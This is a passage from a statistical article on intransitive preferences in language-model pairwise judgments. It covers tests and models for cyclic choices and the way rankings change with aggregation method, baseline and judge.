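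### Are the leftovers more than noise?

As with the strong-transitivity deficit, sampling error alone leaves some cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but a certificate needs a threshold. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, published in April 2026, supplies one. Its statistic adds up the squared misfits, weighted by the number of comparisons n(x,y) of each pair:

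R = Σ n(x,y) · (average strength of x over y − (s(x) − s(y)))²

The test compares R with the values expected if the items' scores explained the choices and the rest were noise. In the paper's simulations with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic part on two overlapping triads, it detected the cycles 82% of the time. The Kendall–Smith test, which counts circular triads, detected them 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

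A significant result on the general test shows that the data don't fit the model, but not which triads are responsible. A test aimed at particular triads can be more powerful if they are the right ones. In one simulation, a test aimed at the three triads involved detected a weak cyclic part 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the general test. When the cyclic part was stronger but the targeted test used ten wrong triads, it detected the cyclic part only 35% of the time, while the general test did so almost every time.

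The method is designed for comparisons that record a margin, such as points in a game, with equal noise for every pair. The noise in log-odds computed from win counts varies between pairs. In the six-item table, the variance for a 19–1 result is about five times that for an 11–9 result. Probabilities read directly from a model's first token have no sampling noise, but then there is nothing to test, because the cyclic part is almost never exactly zero.

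The experiment also needs repeated comparisons. If each pair is compared only once, the test can't separate noise from misfit unless the experimenter names a small set of suspect items beforehand and estimates the noise from the others. With language models, it is easier to run the pairs again.

The test can miss intransitive choices when some pairs haven't been compared. If the compared pairs contain no closed loop, scores can fit any results perfectly, so R is always zero. The paper adds that R can be nonzero only if at least one fully compared triad has a nonzero curl. This seems too strict, since the ring of W, X, Y and Z has no fully compared triad and still leaves a large misfit.

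### Why one triad can stand for three others

In a set of three items, any cyclic part must belong to the only triad there is. With four or more, the same cyclic part can have several descriptions. Take a cycle of equal strength running from B to C to D and back to B. Now take three cycles that all pass through E:

- E → B → C → E
- E → C → D → E
- E → D → B → E

Every pair with E appears once in each direction, so those strengths cancel and leave the original cycle, B → C → D → B. A description with one cycle among B, C and D therefore gives the same choice probabilities as a description with three cycles involving E, and no amount of data can distinguish the two.

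This ambiguity grows with the number of items. For six items, the cyclic part has 10 independent numbers spread over 20 triads. For 50 items, it has 1,176 spread over 19,600. Each triad's curl is still a definite number, but a high curl doesn't prove that the triad is the source of the cycles. Even if B–C–D is the only source, the triads B–C–E, C–D–E and B–D–E also have nonzero curls, because each shares a pair with B–C–D.

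Singh and Davidov resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the description with the fewest triads is the true one. In this example, that description has one triad instead of three. They acknowledge that the assumption generally can't be tested directly.

The shortest description isn't always unique. If the strengths form a four-item cycle, W → X → Y → Z → W, you can split it into two triads along the diagonal from W to Y or the one from X to Z. The two descriptions are equally short but use different triads. Singh and Davidov prove that the shortest description is unique if no two of its triads share more than one item, and they argue that exact ties are rare because they require exact cancellations. With noisy data, however, near-cancellation is enough to make two descriptions practically indistinguishable.

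### Searching for the fewest triads

Their selection method works in four steps:

1. Estimate the cyclic part of every pair.
2. Test which of these estimates differ from zero, correcting for the number of tests, and put a tick next to each pair that passes.
3. Give each triad as many ticks as it has ticked pairs. If there is a single culprit, only that triad should have three.
4. Check whether scores alone fit the data. If not, add the triads with three ticks, then those with two, then those with one, and stop as soon as the fit is adequate.

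An optional last step removes unnecessary triads. Singh and Davidov compare this procedure with the LASSO, a standard regression method that shrinks small effects to zero. In simulations with 20 items and 30 comparisons per pair, their method with this last step selected almost exactly the right number of triads on average, while the LASSO selected four to seven times as many as it should have.

The method also recovered the direction of preference well. In a scenario with two cyclic triads, it got an average of 0.7 of the 190 pairs wrong, compared with 3.8 using scores alone and 8.1 using each pair's average. These simulations favour the method because their cycles did come from a few triads. With few repetitions, it often missed the right triads.

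The paper's application to English football shows how hard it can be to identify the triads responsible for cycles. It uses the 380 Premier League matches of 2022–23, in which each of 20 teams played every other team twice. The outcome is the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each team's chances. A model with only one score per team clearly didn't fit, but the LASSO selected no triads. The new method found 54 triads with one tick and none with more, then pruned them to three.

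With 20 teams, every pair lies in 18 triads, so the 54 triads with a single tick mean that only three pairs stood out as surprising. The method then chose a third team for each pair from 18 candidates, with little evidence to guide the choice. One of the final triads isn't circular, since the fitted values still rank Manchester City above both Leeds and Leicester, and Leeds above Leicester.

Using this method on language models would require many repetitions and a preference strength for every pair. Singh and Davidov sketch a version for win–loss data that gives each pair its own log-odds instead of a difference of scores, but they leave the estimators and tests for future work.

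### A Bayesian model for win counts

A model that does take win counts is the Bayesian intransitive Bradley–Terry model, which dates from January 2026. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, extend it and include the original as a special case. The log-odds of each choice are a difference of scores plus a cyclic part:

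log-odds of x over y = s(x) − s(y) + cyclic part of (x, y)

A *shrinkage prior* treats most of the cyclic part as probably close to zero but allows a few large exceptions if the data support them. The model can therefore handle choices whether or not they follow scores, without the analyst deciding beforehand. The prior also keeps the strengths finite when results are unanimous.

The method gives a range of plausible values for each triad's curl and a probability that the choices satisfy weak or strong stochastic transitivity. It can also sort the items into ordered groups, much like cautious blocks, with good support for every claim that one group beats another.

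However, the model doesn't identify which triads are responsible for a cycle. Different combinations of triads can describe the same cycle, and the model uses a mathematical convention that spreads the intransitivity over several triads. For a cycle among B, C and D in a set of four items, the convention gives that triad a coefficient of 3/4 and each of the other three a coefficient of magnitude 1/4. The prior doesn't favour descriptions with few triads either, because it shrinks combinations of triads.

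The method can use incomplete tables, but Okahara and colleagues warn that its estimates for pairs that were never compared are extrapolations. With few runs per pair, the prior largely determines how much of the cyclic part remains.

The extension can look for causes of the cycles rather than for particular items or triples. It adds characteristics of each pair and measures how much of the cyclic part they explain. If a characteristic of single items, such as a person's age, simply adds to or subtracts from an item's appeal, it changes only the scores and can't explain any of the cyclic part. Characteristics of the pair can explain some of it, so one could test the rule suggested earlier for the runaway-car dilemmas, that occupation counts only when both people are of working age. Such a rule would explain many circular triads, whichever items they contain.

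### Can single items be blamed?

The lack-of-fit paper identifies individual teams involved in cycles in National Basketball Association data. It removes circular triads of teams one after another until none remain, and calls the removed teams cyclical. In the 2023–24 season, 12 of the 30 teams were classified this way. But the rule counts an even record between two teams as part of a cycle, and teams meet only a few times per season, so many of these cycles may be due to chance.

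Comparing seasons suggests the same. On average, about 30% of the teams named in either of two seasons were named in both, compared with about 25% expected for two random lists of 12 teams. This check is imperfect because teams change between seasons. It would work much better with a language model, because an experimenter can query the same model again and see whether the same items come up.

Chawla and colleagues provide the most specific evidence about single items. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 US cities, 13.8% of the triads that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average. Denver, the 19th largest US city, ranks 3rd in two components of their mixture fit (weights 29% and 12%) and 41st in the component with the largest weight. Louisville, the 24th largest, shows a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 14B.

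Violations arise when the model ranks Denver high in some answers and low in others. Always ranking it third, even wrongly, would not cause them, because a single set of scores could reproduce that mistake. Suppose the model ranks Denver 3rd in 41% of its answers and 41st in the rest, and always orders the other cities the same way. It then picks each city between those two positions over Denver 59% of the time, regardless of the city's size, but strong transitivity would require a higher percentage for the larger ones. Denver would then be much like A in the six-item table, with many violations but no cycle.

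Denver also accounts for only a small share of the violations. Each of the 50 cities is in 1,176 of the 19,600 triads. At the reported rates, Denver is involved in about 160 of the roughly 1,120 violations, or 15%. Leaving it out would lower the average rate only from 5.7% to about 5.2%.

The 13.8% calls for some caution, because one of 50 cities must have the highest rate and Denver's triads aren't independent, since they all rest on the same 49 pairs. A city's rate also depends on its place in the ranking and on how close its neighbours are. Chawla and colleagues simulated tables from a single ranking, and Denver's rate in those tables would be a fair baseline, but they don't report it. Still, Denver and Louisville are also near the top in the paper's appendix, where the average rate is much higher, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on how the team counted violations.

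Searching for the fewest triads that describe the cyclic part would be a poor way to find an item like this. Each triad covers only two of the item's 49 pairs, so if the cyclic part is nonzero on all of them, the search would return at least 25 triads for that one item.

### What a sorted picture shows

Chawla and colleagues also plot GPT-OSS 20B's choices in the runaway-car dilemmas as a 50-by-50 grid, with the items sorted by Borda score. The grid has visible patches, for example in the bottom-right corner, where groups of items do better or worse against each other than expected from their Borda scores. If the choices followed a single ranking, the colours would change smoothly away from the diagonal. The items in these patches are worth a closer look because independent noise would scatter the exceptions rather than cluster them.

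A patch of exceptions can occur without a cycle. If you sort the six-item table by Borda score, A comes fourth and its wins over B, C and D look like three exceptions in a row, but they fit a transitive order with A at the top.

The picture can also be misleading about which pair is responsible for a cycle. In the Borda order B, C, D, the only exception in the cycle is D's win over B. But the items' Borda scores are close, and if the order were C, D, B, the exception would be B's win over C. The cycle itself gives no reason to single out any one of its three choices.

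Sorting by Borda score can hide a cycle completely. In the rock–paper–scissors arrangement with three equally large groups, every item has the same score, so the sorted grid mixes the groups at random and looks like noise. Sorting by group would show the cycle, but the experimenter would have to know the groups first.

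## What can be trusted in a ranking built from such choices?

In the six-item table, A ranks fourth by Borda score, although it won a majority against each of the other items. Other common methods rank A first.

| Method | Order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B, C, D, A, E, F | Total wins: 69, 65, 62, 57, 28, 19 |
| Bradley–Terry | B, C, D, A, E, F | Fitted scores: 0.77, 0.61, 0.49, 0.30, −0.87, −1.30 |
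| Copeland | A, then B, C and D tied, then E, F | Items beaten: 5, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 |
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D, E, F | Contradicts 83 of the 300 runs |

The *Kemeny ranking* is the order that contradicts the fewest individual choices. Putting A above B, for example, contradicts the 9 runs in which the model picked B. Across all 15 pairs, the Kemeny ranking contradicts 83 choices, while the Borda order contradicts 91.

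Borda and Bradley–Terry always rank items in the same order when every pair has the same number of runs. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and with equal runs per pair, a higher score means more expected wins.

A comes fourth because of its weak results against E and F, which the model otherwise rarely picks, and the cycle has little to do with it. Without those two items, A would have 34 wins, B 31, C 28 and D 27, so A would come first under Borda too. An experimenter can therefore change which item comes first by adding or removing items that nobody would rank near the top.

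### Which methods keep the blocks in order?

Copeland scores always rank items in a higher block above items in a lower one. An item in the higher block beats every item in the blocks below it. An item in a lower block can beat only other items in its own block or items further down, so it always has fewer wins.

The Kemeny ranking also keeps the blocks in order. If it didn't, somewhere in the list an item from a lower block would be directly above one from a higher block. Swapping those two would affect no other pair and would reduce the number of contradicted runs, because most runs favour the item from the higher block, so the original list couldn't have been the best one. This makes the ranking easier to find, since each block can be solved separately. In the six-item table, that means trying 6 orders of B, C and D instead of 720 orders of all six items.

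Borda and Bradley–Terry don't guarantee this, because they add up the sizes of the majorities over all opponents, so A's five narrow wins count for less than B's two near-unanimous ones.

That isn't necessarily a defect, because the methods measure different things. The Borda score measures how often an item would beat a randomly chosen rival, whereas Copeland and Kemeny put an item first if it beats each rival more often than not. There may be no correct answer to which of A and B ranks higher until someone specifies what the ranking is for. A's first place under Copeland and Kemeny is also weakly supported. If the true choice probabilities equaled the observed shares, A would win all five majorities again in only about 12% of repeat experiments.

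*Elo ratings* change after every comparison, so the result also depends on the arbitrary order in which the comparisons arrive, as *Joint Consistency* (2026) points out. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites earlier work in which the final leaderboard depended on both the judge and the aggregation method.

### Equal scores from a perfect cycle

Suppose a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 80% of the time. Each item wins 80% of its runs against one rival and 20% against the other, or 50% overall. Equal Bradley–Terry scores reproduce those totals exactly, so equal scores are the best fit.

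With 20 runs per pair, all three items would get the same number of wins, and so equal scores, only about 3% of the time. Otherwise the fit scores at least one item above another, typically by about 0.3, which would correspond to a choice probability of 57%. Each item is equally likely to rank first, and repeating the experiment may well give a different order.

More runs make the gaps smaller but don't remove them, so a leaderboard with enough decimal places will still show an order. Confidence intervals would help, since they would usually overlap. But a reader who saw three overlapping intervals would probably conclude that the model had no preference among the items, even though it had a strong preference in every pair.

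### Rankings against a single baseline

Comparing every pair takes many comparisons, so many benchmarks compare each item only with one fixed *baseline* (also called an anchor) and rank items by their win rate against it. The next table shows the six items ranked this way, with each in turn as the baseline and the baseline itself counted as winning half of its runs.

| Baseline | Resulting order |
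|---|---|
| A | A, then B, C and E tied, then D and F tied |
| B | D, A, B, C, then E and F tied |
| C | B, A, C, D, E, F |
| D | C, A, D, B, E, F |
| E | B, C, D, A, E, F |
| F | B and C tied, then D, E, A, F |

B, C and D each come first against the next item in the cycle. With F as the baseline, A even falls below E.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, an item that beats another also does at least as well as the other against any third item, so every baseline gives the same order apart from ties. If that condition fails, different baselines can give different orders even when the majority graph is transitive.

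*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge compares each model's answer with GPT-4-Turbo's, and the models are ranked by win rate. The team compared all pairs of 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the main judge and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a weaker one, both at temperature 0. They read the preferences from token probabilities, showed each pair of answers in both orders, queried each order twice and averaged the results.

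They used two measures of non-transitivity. The first is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models are inconsistent. A preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and ties can produce violations, so only 2 of the 14 patterns that count are cycles. (The appendix also lists two patterns that are consistent, such as B over A, B over C, and A over C, probably through a typing error.)

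The second measure is the distance between each pair's observed choice probability and the probability predicted from the other two pairs in its triad under the Bradley–Terry model. In log-odds, each prediction is off by exactly the triad's curl, so this measure can be large even when the triad contains no cycle.

The team picked one set of three models for each combination of large and small quality gaps. The table shows the first measure with and without the band for ties.

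| Gap from first to second; second to third | GPT-4-Turbo | Without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large; large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large; small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small; large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Small; small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, violations were most common when all three models were close in quality. Xu and colleagues also conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is much less transitive. The second measure supports this, with values of about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. On the first measure, however, most of the difference between the judges comes from ties. Without ties, both judges produced cycles on less than 3% of instructions, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was not clearly worse.

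GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties arise because its choices often depend on which answer comes first. This was true of at least one of its three choices on over 96% of instructions, and averaging such a choice over the two orders gives a result near 50%.

Position bias explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations too. In the triad of similar models, none of its three choices depended on the order of the answers for 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of those 217 produced a violation. The other 588 produced 67. The paper correctly argues that position bias can't be the only cause, because some violations remain without it, but in this triad only one instruction supports this. Other prompts provide slightly more support. When the judge reasoned first, followed a checklist and could declare ties, 10 of the 181 instructions with order-independent choices produced violations.

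Showing each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44% compared with picking an order at random. It didn't help with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first made its choices depend less on position but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. This fits the earlier finding that older models became less transitive when they wrote out their reasoning.

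### How much did the baseline matter?

Averaging the judgments over all 805 instructions left no cycles among the 20 models. A cycle appeared only when the team used a single query in a random order for each comparison. In that case, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The rankings still depended on the baseline. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in any two rankings. For example, the judge rated GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o as equal when it compared them directly, but GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 72% against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o had 68%.

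Keeping exactly the same rank among 20 models is a demanding test, though. A win rate from 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, and many of these models have similar win rates, so sampling error alone could move some of them by a place. The paper doesn't separate sampling error from real effects of the baseline.

Its remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. The team compared the results with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Agreement rose from 82.1% to 86.3% on Kendall's τ, which is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for reversed ones. With 20 models, that means 13 of the 190 pairs were in the opposite order to the human ranking instead of 17. Both percentages include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, and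 that correction made a much larger difference. Without it, AlpacaEval's agreement was only 63.2%, or 35 pairs in the opposite order.

The team also proposes SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer pairings and adds models one at a time. It compares each new model first with a random model that already has a score, then repeatedly with the one whose score is closest to its own, for about log₂(M) opponents when M models are already ranked. For 20 models this takes 65 pairings instead of 190, and the resulting ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well.

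A ranking from a round robin doesn't depend on one baseline, but it still depends on which models take part, just as A's place depended on E and F.

### Do newer judges have the same problem?

Both of these judges are long out of date. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran a larger version with five newer open-weight judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each judge compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, for 866,250 comparisons in total.

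The ranking still depended on the choice of baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking that used Gemma 3 27B as the baseline had a Kendall's τ of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, so about 5 of the 231 pairs were reversed. When the baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, τ was 0.818 and 21 pairs were reversed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this mainly to lost information. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts can't help rank the others. A very weak baseline has the opposite problem, so they recommend a middling one. Their explanation doesn't depend on intransitivity. They assume that transitivity holds well enough after averaging over hundreds of prompts, so the study updates the finding about baselines but doesn't establish how often newer judges produce cycles.

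They also report that the choice of baseline affects agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge. The gap between the best and worst baseline was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, and the gap between the best and worst judge was 0.18. But they tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst usually grows with the number tried. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison. They were about 0.06 across baselines for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.07 across judges, so the choice of baseline seems to matter about as much as the choice of judge, but not more.

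Repeating the judgments changes the overall ranking less than one might expect. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten models ten times at temperature 0. About 5% of individual verdicts changed between runs, but the sets of top models stayed the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The noisier Sonnet judges produced different top-three or top-five sets in about half of the pairs of runs.

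Even with Gemini as the judge, 4 to 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable when Ayyagari resampled the prompts as well as the runs. Most of that uncertainty came from the limited set of prompts, so repeating the same prompts wouldn't reduce it. Changing the judge had a bigger effect. Of 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in every run with Gemini, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them. Some answers were cut off at a length limit, which may have affected the comparison between judges.

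### Sorting a cycle

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to sort the items. Sorting algorithms skip a comparison when the answer seems to follow from earlier ones. For example, if x beats y and y beats z, they don't compare x with z. That inference can be wrong if the judge's choices are cyclic.

In this example, the judge compares only B, C and D and always follows the majorities in the six-item table. *Insertion sort* puts the first two items in order, then compares each new item with those in the list, starting from the lowest, and moves it up until it loses.

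- If the sort starts with B and C, B wins. D then loses to C, so the result is B, C, D.
- If it starts with C and D, C wins. B then loses to D, so the result is C, D, B.
- If it starts with D and B, D wins. C then loses to B, so the result is D, B, C.

The same judge with the same fixed answers gives three different rankings, depending only on which items the program reads first. In each case the sort stops after two comparisons and skips the third, which would have revealed the cycle. Every answer it collected therefore agrees with the ranking it returns.

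A knockout tournament has the same problem. If two of the three items play first and the winner meets the third, the one that skipped the first round always wins. (If D skips it, B beats C and D beats B.)

Intransitive choices do limited damage to a ranking, at least when the judge gives fixed answers. Insertion sort and merge sort compare every pair of items that end up next to each other, and each item in the finished list beats the next. Since no item in a lower block beats an item in a higher one, the list must go through the blocks in the right order. Only the order inside a block depends on the starting order. This may be harmless when the blocks are small, but if all the items form one block, the starting order could determine almost the whole ranking.

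This matters in practice because, as Agrawal and colleagues note, several methods for ranking search results use heapsort, another sorting algorithm. They also cite a theorem by Dey (2017) that finding the items with the highest Copeland score can require a number of comparisons proportional to n², so no method of skipping pairs can avoid this in every case. If the top block is small, far fewer comparisons are enough. A quick check is to run the sort from several random starting orders and see which items move.

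### What to publish when no single order fits

The experimenter can publish the blocks in order and leave the items within each block tied. The majority graph supports everything in this ranking, and readers can see where the cycles are. If a user needs exactly five items and the block at the cutoff has too many, Agrawal and colleagues suggest breaking the tie with other information, such as the score from an earlier keyword search.

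A single reversed arrow can merge most of the tiers, and tiers don't reflect the size of the majorities. They work best if the experimenter also reports how often the same tiers reappear under resampling.

**Rank intervals.** The experimenter can give each item a range of possible ranks instead of a single rank by testing whether each pair of items differs significantly in total wins. An item's best possible rank is one plus the number of items significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number significantly below it.

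In the six-item table, B leads A by 12 wins, but that difference has a standard error of about 7. After a correction for testing 15 pairs, the only significant differences are between the top four items and the bottom two. A, B, C and D therefore each get a rank range of 1 to 4, and E and F each get 5 to 6. All four ranking methods in the first table also rank A, B, C and D above E and F.

Intervals measure sampling error, not whether an order makes sense. If the model gave the same shares over 2,000 runs per pair, the intervals would shrink to single ranks, with B first, C second, D third and A fourth. The cycle would remain, and the model would still pick A over B 55% of the time. Intervals based only on repeated runs also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which was the larger part in Ayyagari's data.

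If a cycle arises from pooling different prompts or kinds of items, as some did in Llama 4's averaged moral choices, ranking each prompt or kind of item separately may remove it. A user who always words the question the same way is also better served by the ranking for that wording than by an average across wordings.

But every split leaves less data in each group: dividing the table's 300 runs among 12 settings would leave fewer than two runs per pair in each. Many of the separate sets may still be cyclic, as 24 of the 60 sets of moral choices were. Someone who tries enough ways of dividing the data will find one without cycles, so the experimenter should choose the groups before looking at the results. Groups that a user can recognize, such as prompt wordings, are safer than components from a fitted mixture, because nobody can tell in advance which component the model will follow.

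The last option replaces the ranking with a probability distribution over items. The distribution comes from a game in which two players each name an item, and the player whose item the model prefers wins. If a cycle runs through the best items, a player who always names the same one loses to an opponent who knows which it is. The best strategy is to draw an item at random, with weights chosen so that no rival item beats the draw more than half the time.

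For B, C and D alone, the weights are 33%, 27% and 40%. You can check these weights against B. C beats B 20% of the time, D beats B 70% of the time, and B against itself counts as half a win, so the weighted average is 50%.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove two results about this approach for models trained on human preferences. A single score per item can match the direction of every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The best strategy uses more than one item if and only if no item beats all the others by majority. They see the second result as an advantage, because a model trained this way can keep giving several kinds of answers rather than just one.

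A lottery suits a system that must choose repeatedly, such as a chatbot deciding how to answer a common question, but it's much less useful as a ranking. It gives no weight to anything below the top block, so it doesn't rank E against F. It can also be extremely sensitive to narrow wins. In the full six-item table, A gets 100% because it beats every other item, even though its majorities may be due to chance. A hospital ranking patients would need a very good reason to let a random draw decide between them, although an arbitrary tie-break hidden in the software is hardly better. Pokharel and colleagues make a similar point about homeless households whose priority depends on how an algorithm happens to resolve a judge's contradictions.

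Tiers and intervals together are probably the best default for most published rankings, because intervals show which differences could be due to chance and tiers show where more data wouldn't produce an order.

### What a ranking should disclose

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of wins, with the number of runs for each pair. It takes up little space, and it lets readers apply another method or look for cycles themselves. A ranking alone, or a list of scores, doesn't. Readers also need to know:

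- **How the experimenter asked.** This includes the exact model version, the wording, the temperature, whether the model reasoned first, and whether each pair appeared in both orders. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, with the rate at which verdicts change, and results from more than one judge.
- **Which pairs were compared.** If a baseline was used, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise reporting how often it gave different verdicts on two models, since only those cases help to rank them. The share in their data ranged from 45% to 61%. At the lower figure, reliably detecting that one model wins 55% of the informative cases would take 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. If a sorting algorithm chose the pairs, the starting order matters. If pairs are missing for other reasons, the remaining comparisons must still link all the items, which *A Judge-Aware Ranking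 Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) checks before fitting any scores.
- **How the choices became a ranking.** The method and its treatment of ties belong here, along with any items that a second method would place differently.
- **How consistent the choices were.** This means the number of circular triads, the number expected by chance, and the sizes of the blocks. Pokharel and colleagues recommend also reporting how well rankings from separate runs agree. In their simulations with 30 items, the coefficient ζ stayed near 0.86 whether they sampled 20% of the pairs or all of them, but with 20% the rankings from two samples had a τ of only about 0.55. A high ζ with low agreement suggests that the ranking needs more comparisons, not a better judge.
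- **How certain each position is.** That means rank intervals, with a statement of what was resampled, and the neighbours that the data can't separate. It also helps to know how few choices would change the top place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) makes this point in its title about rankings fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. In the six-item table, reversing 3 of the 300 runs, all between B and C, would put C first under Borda.
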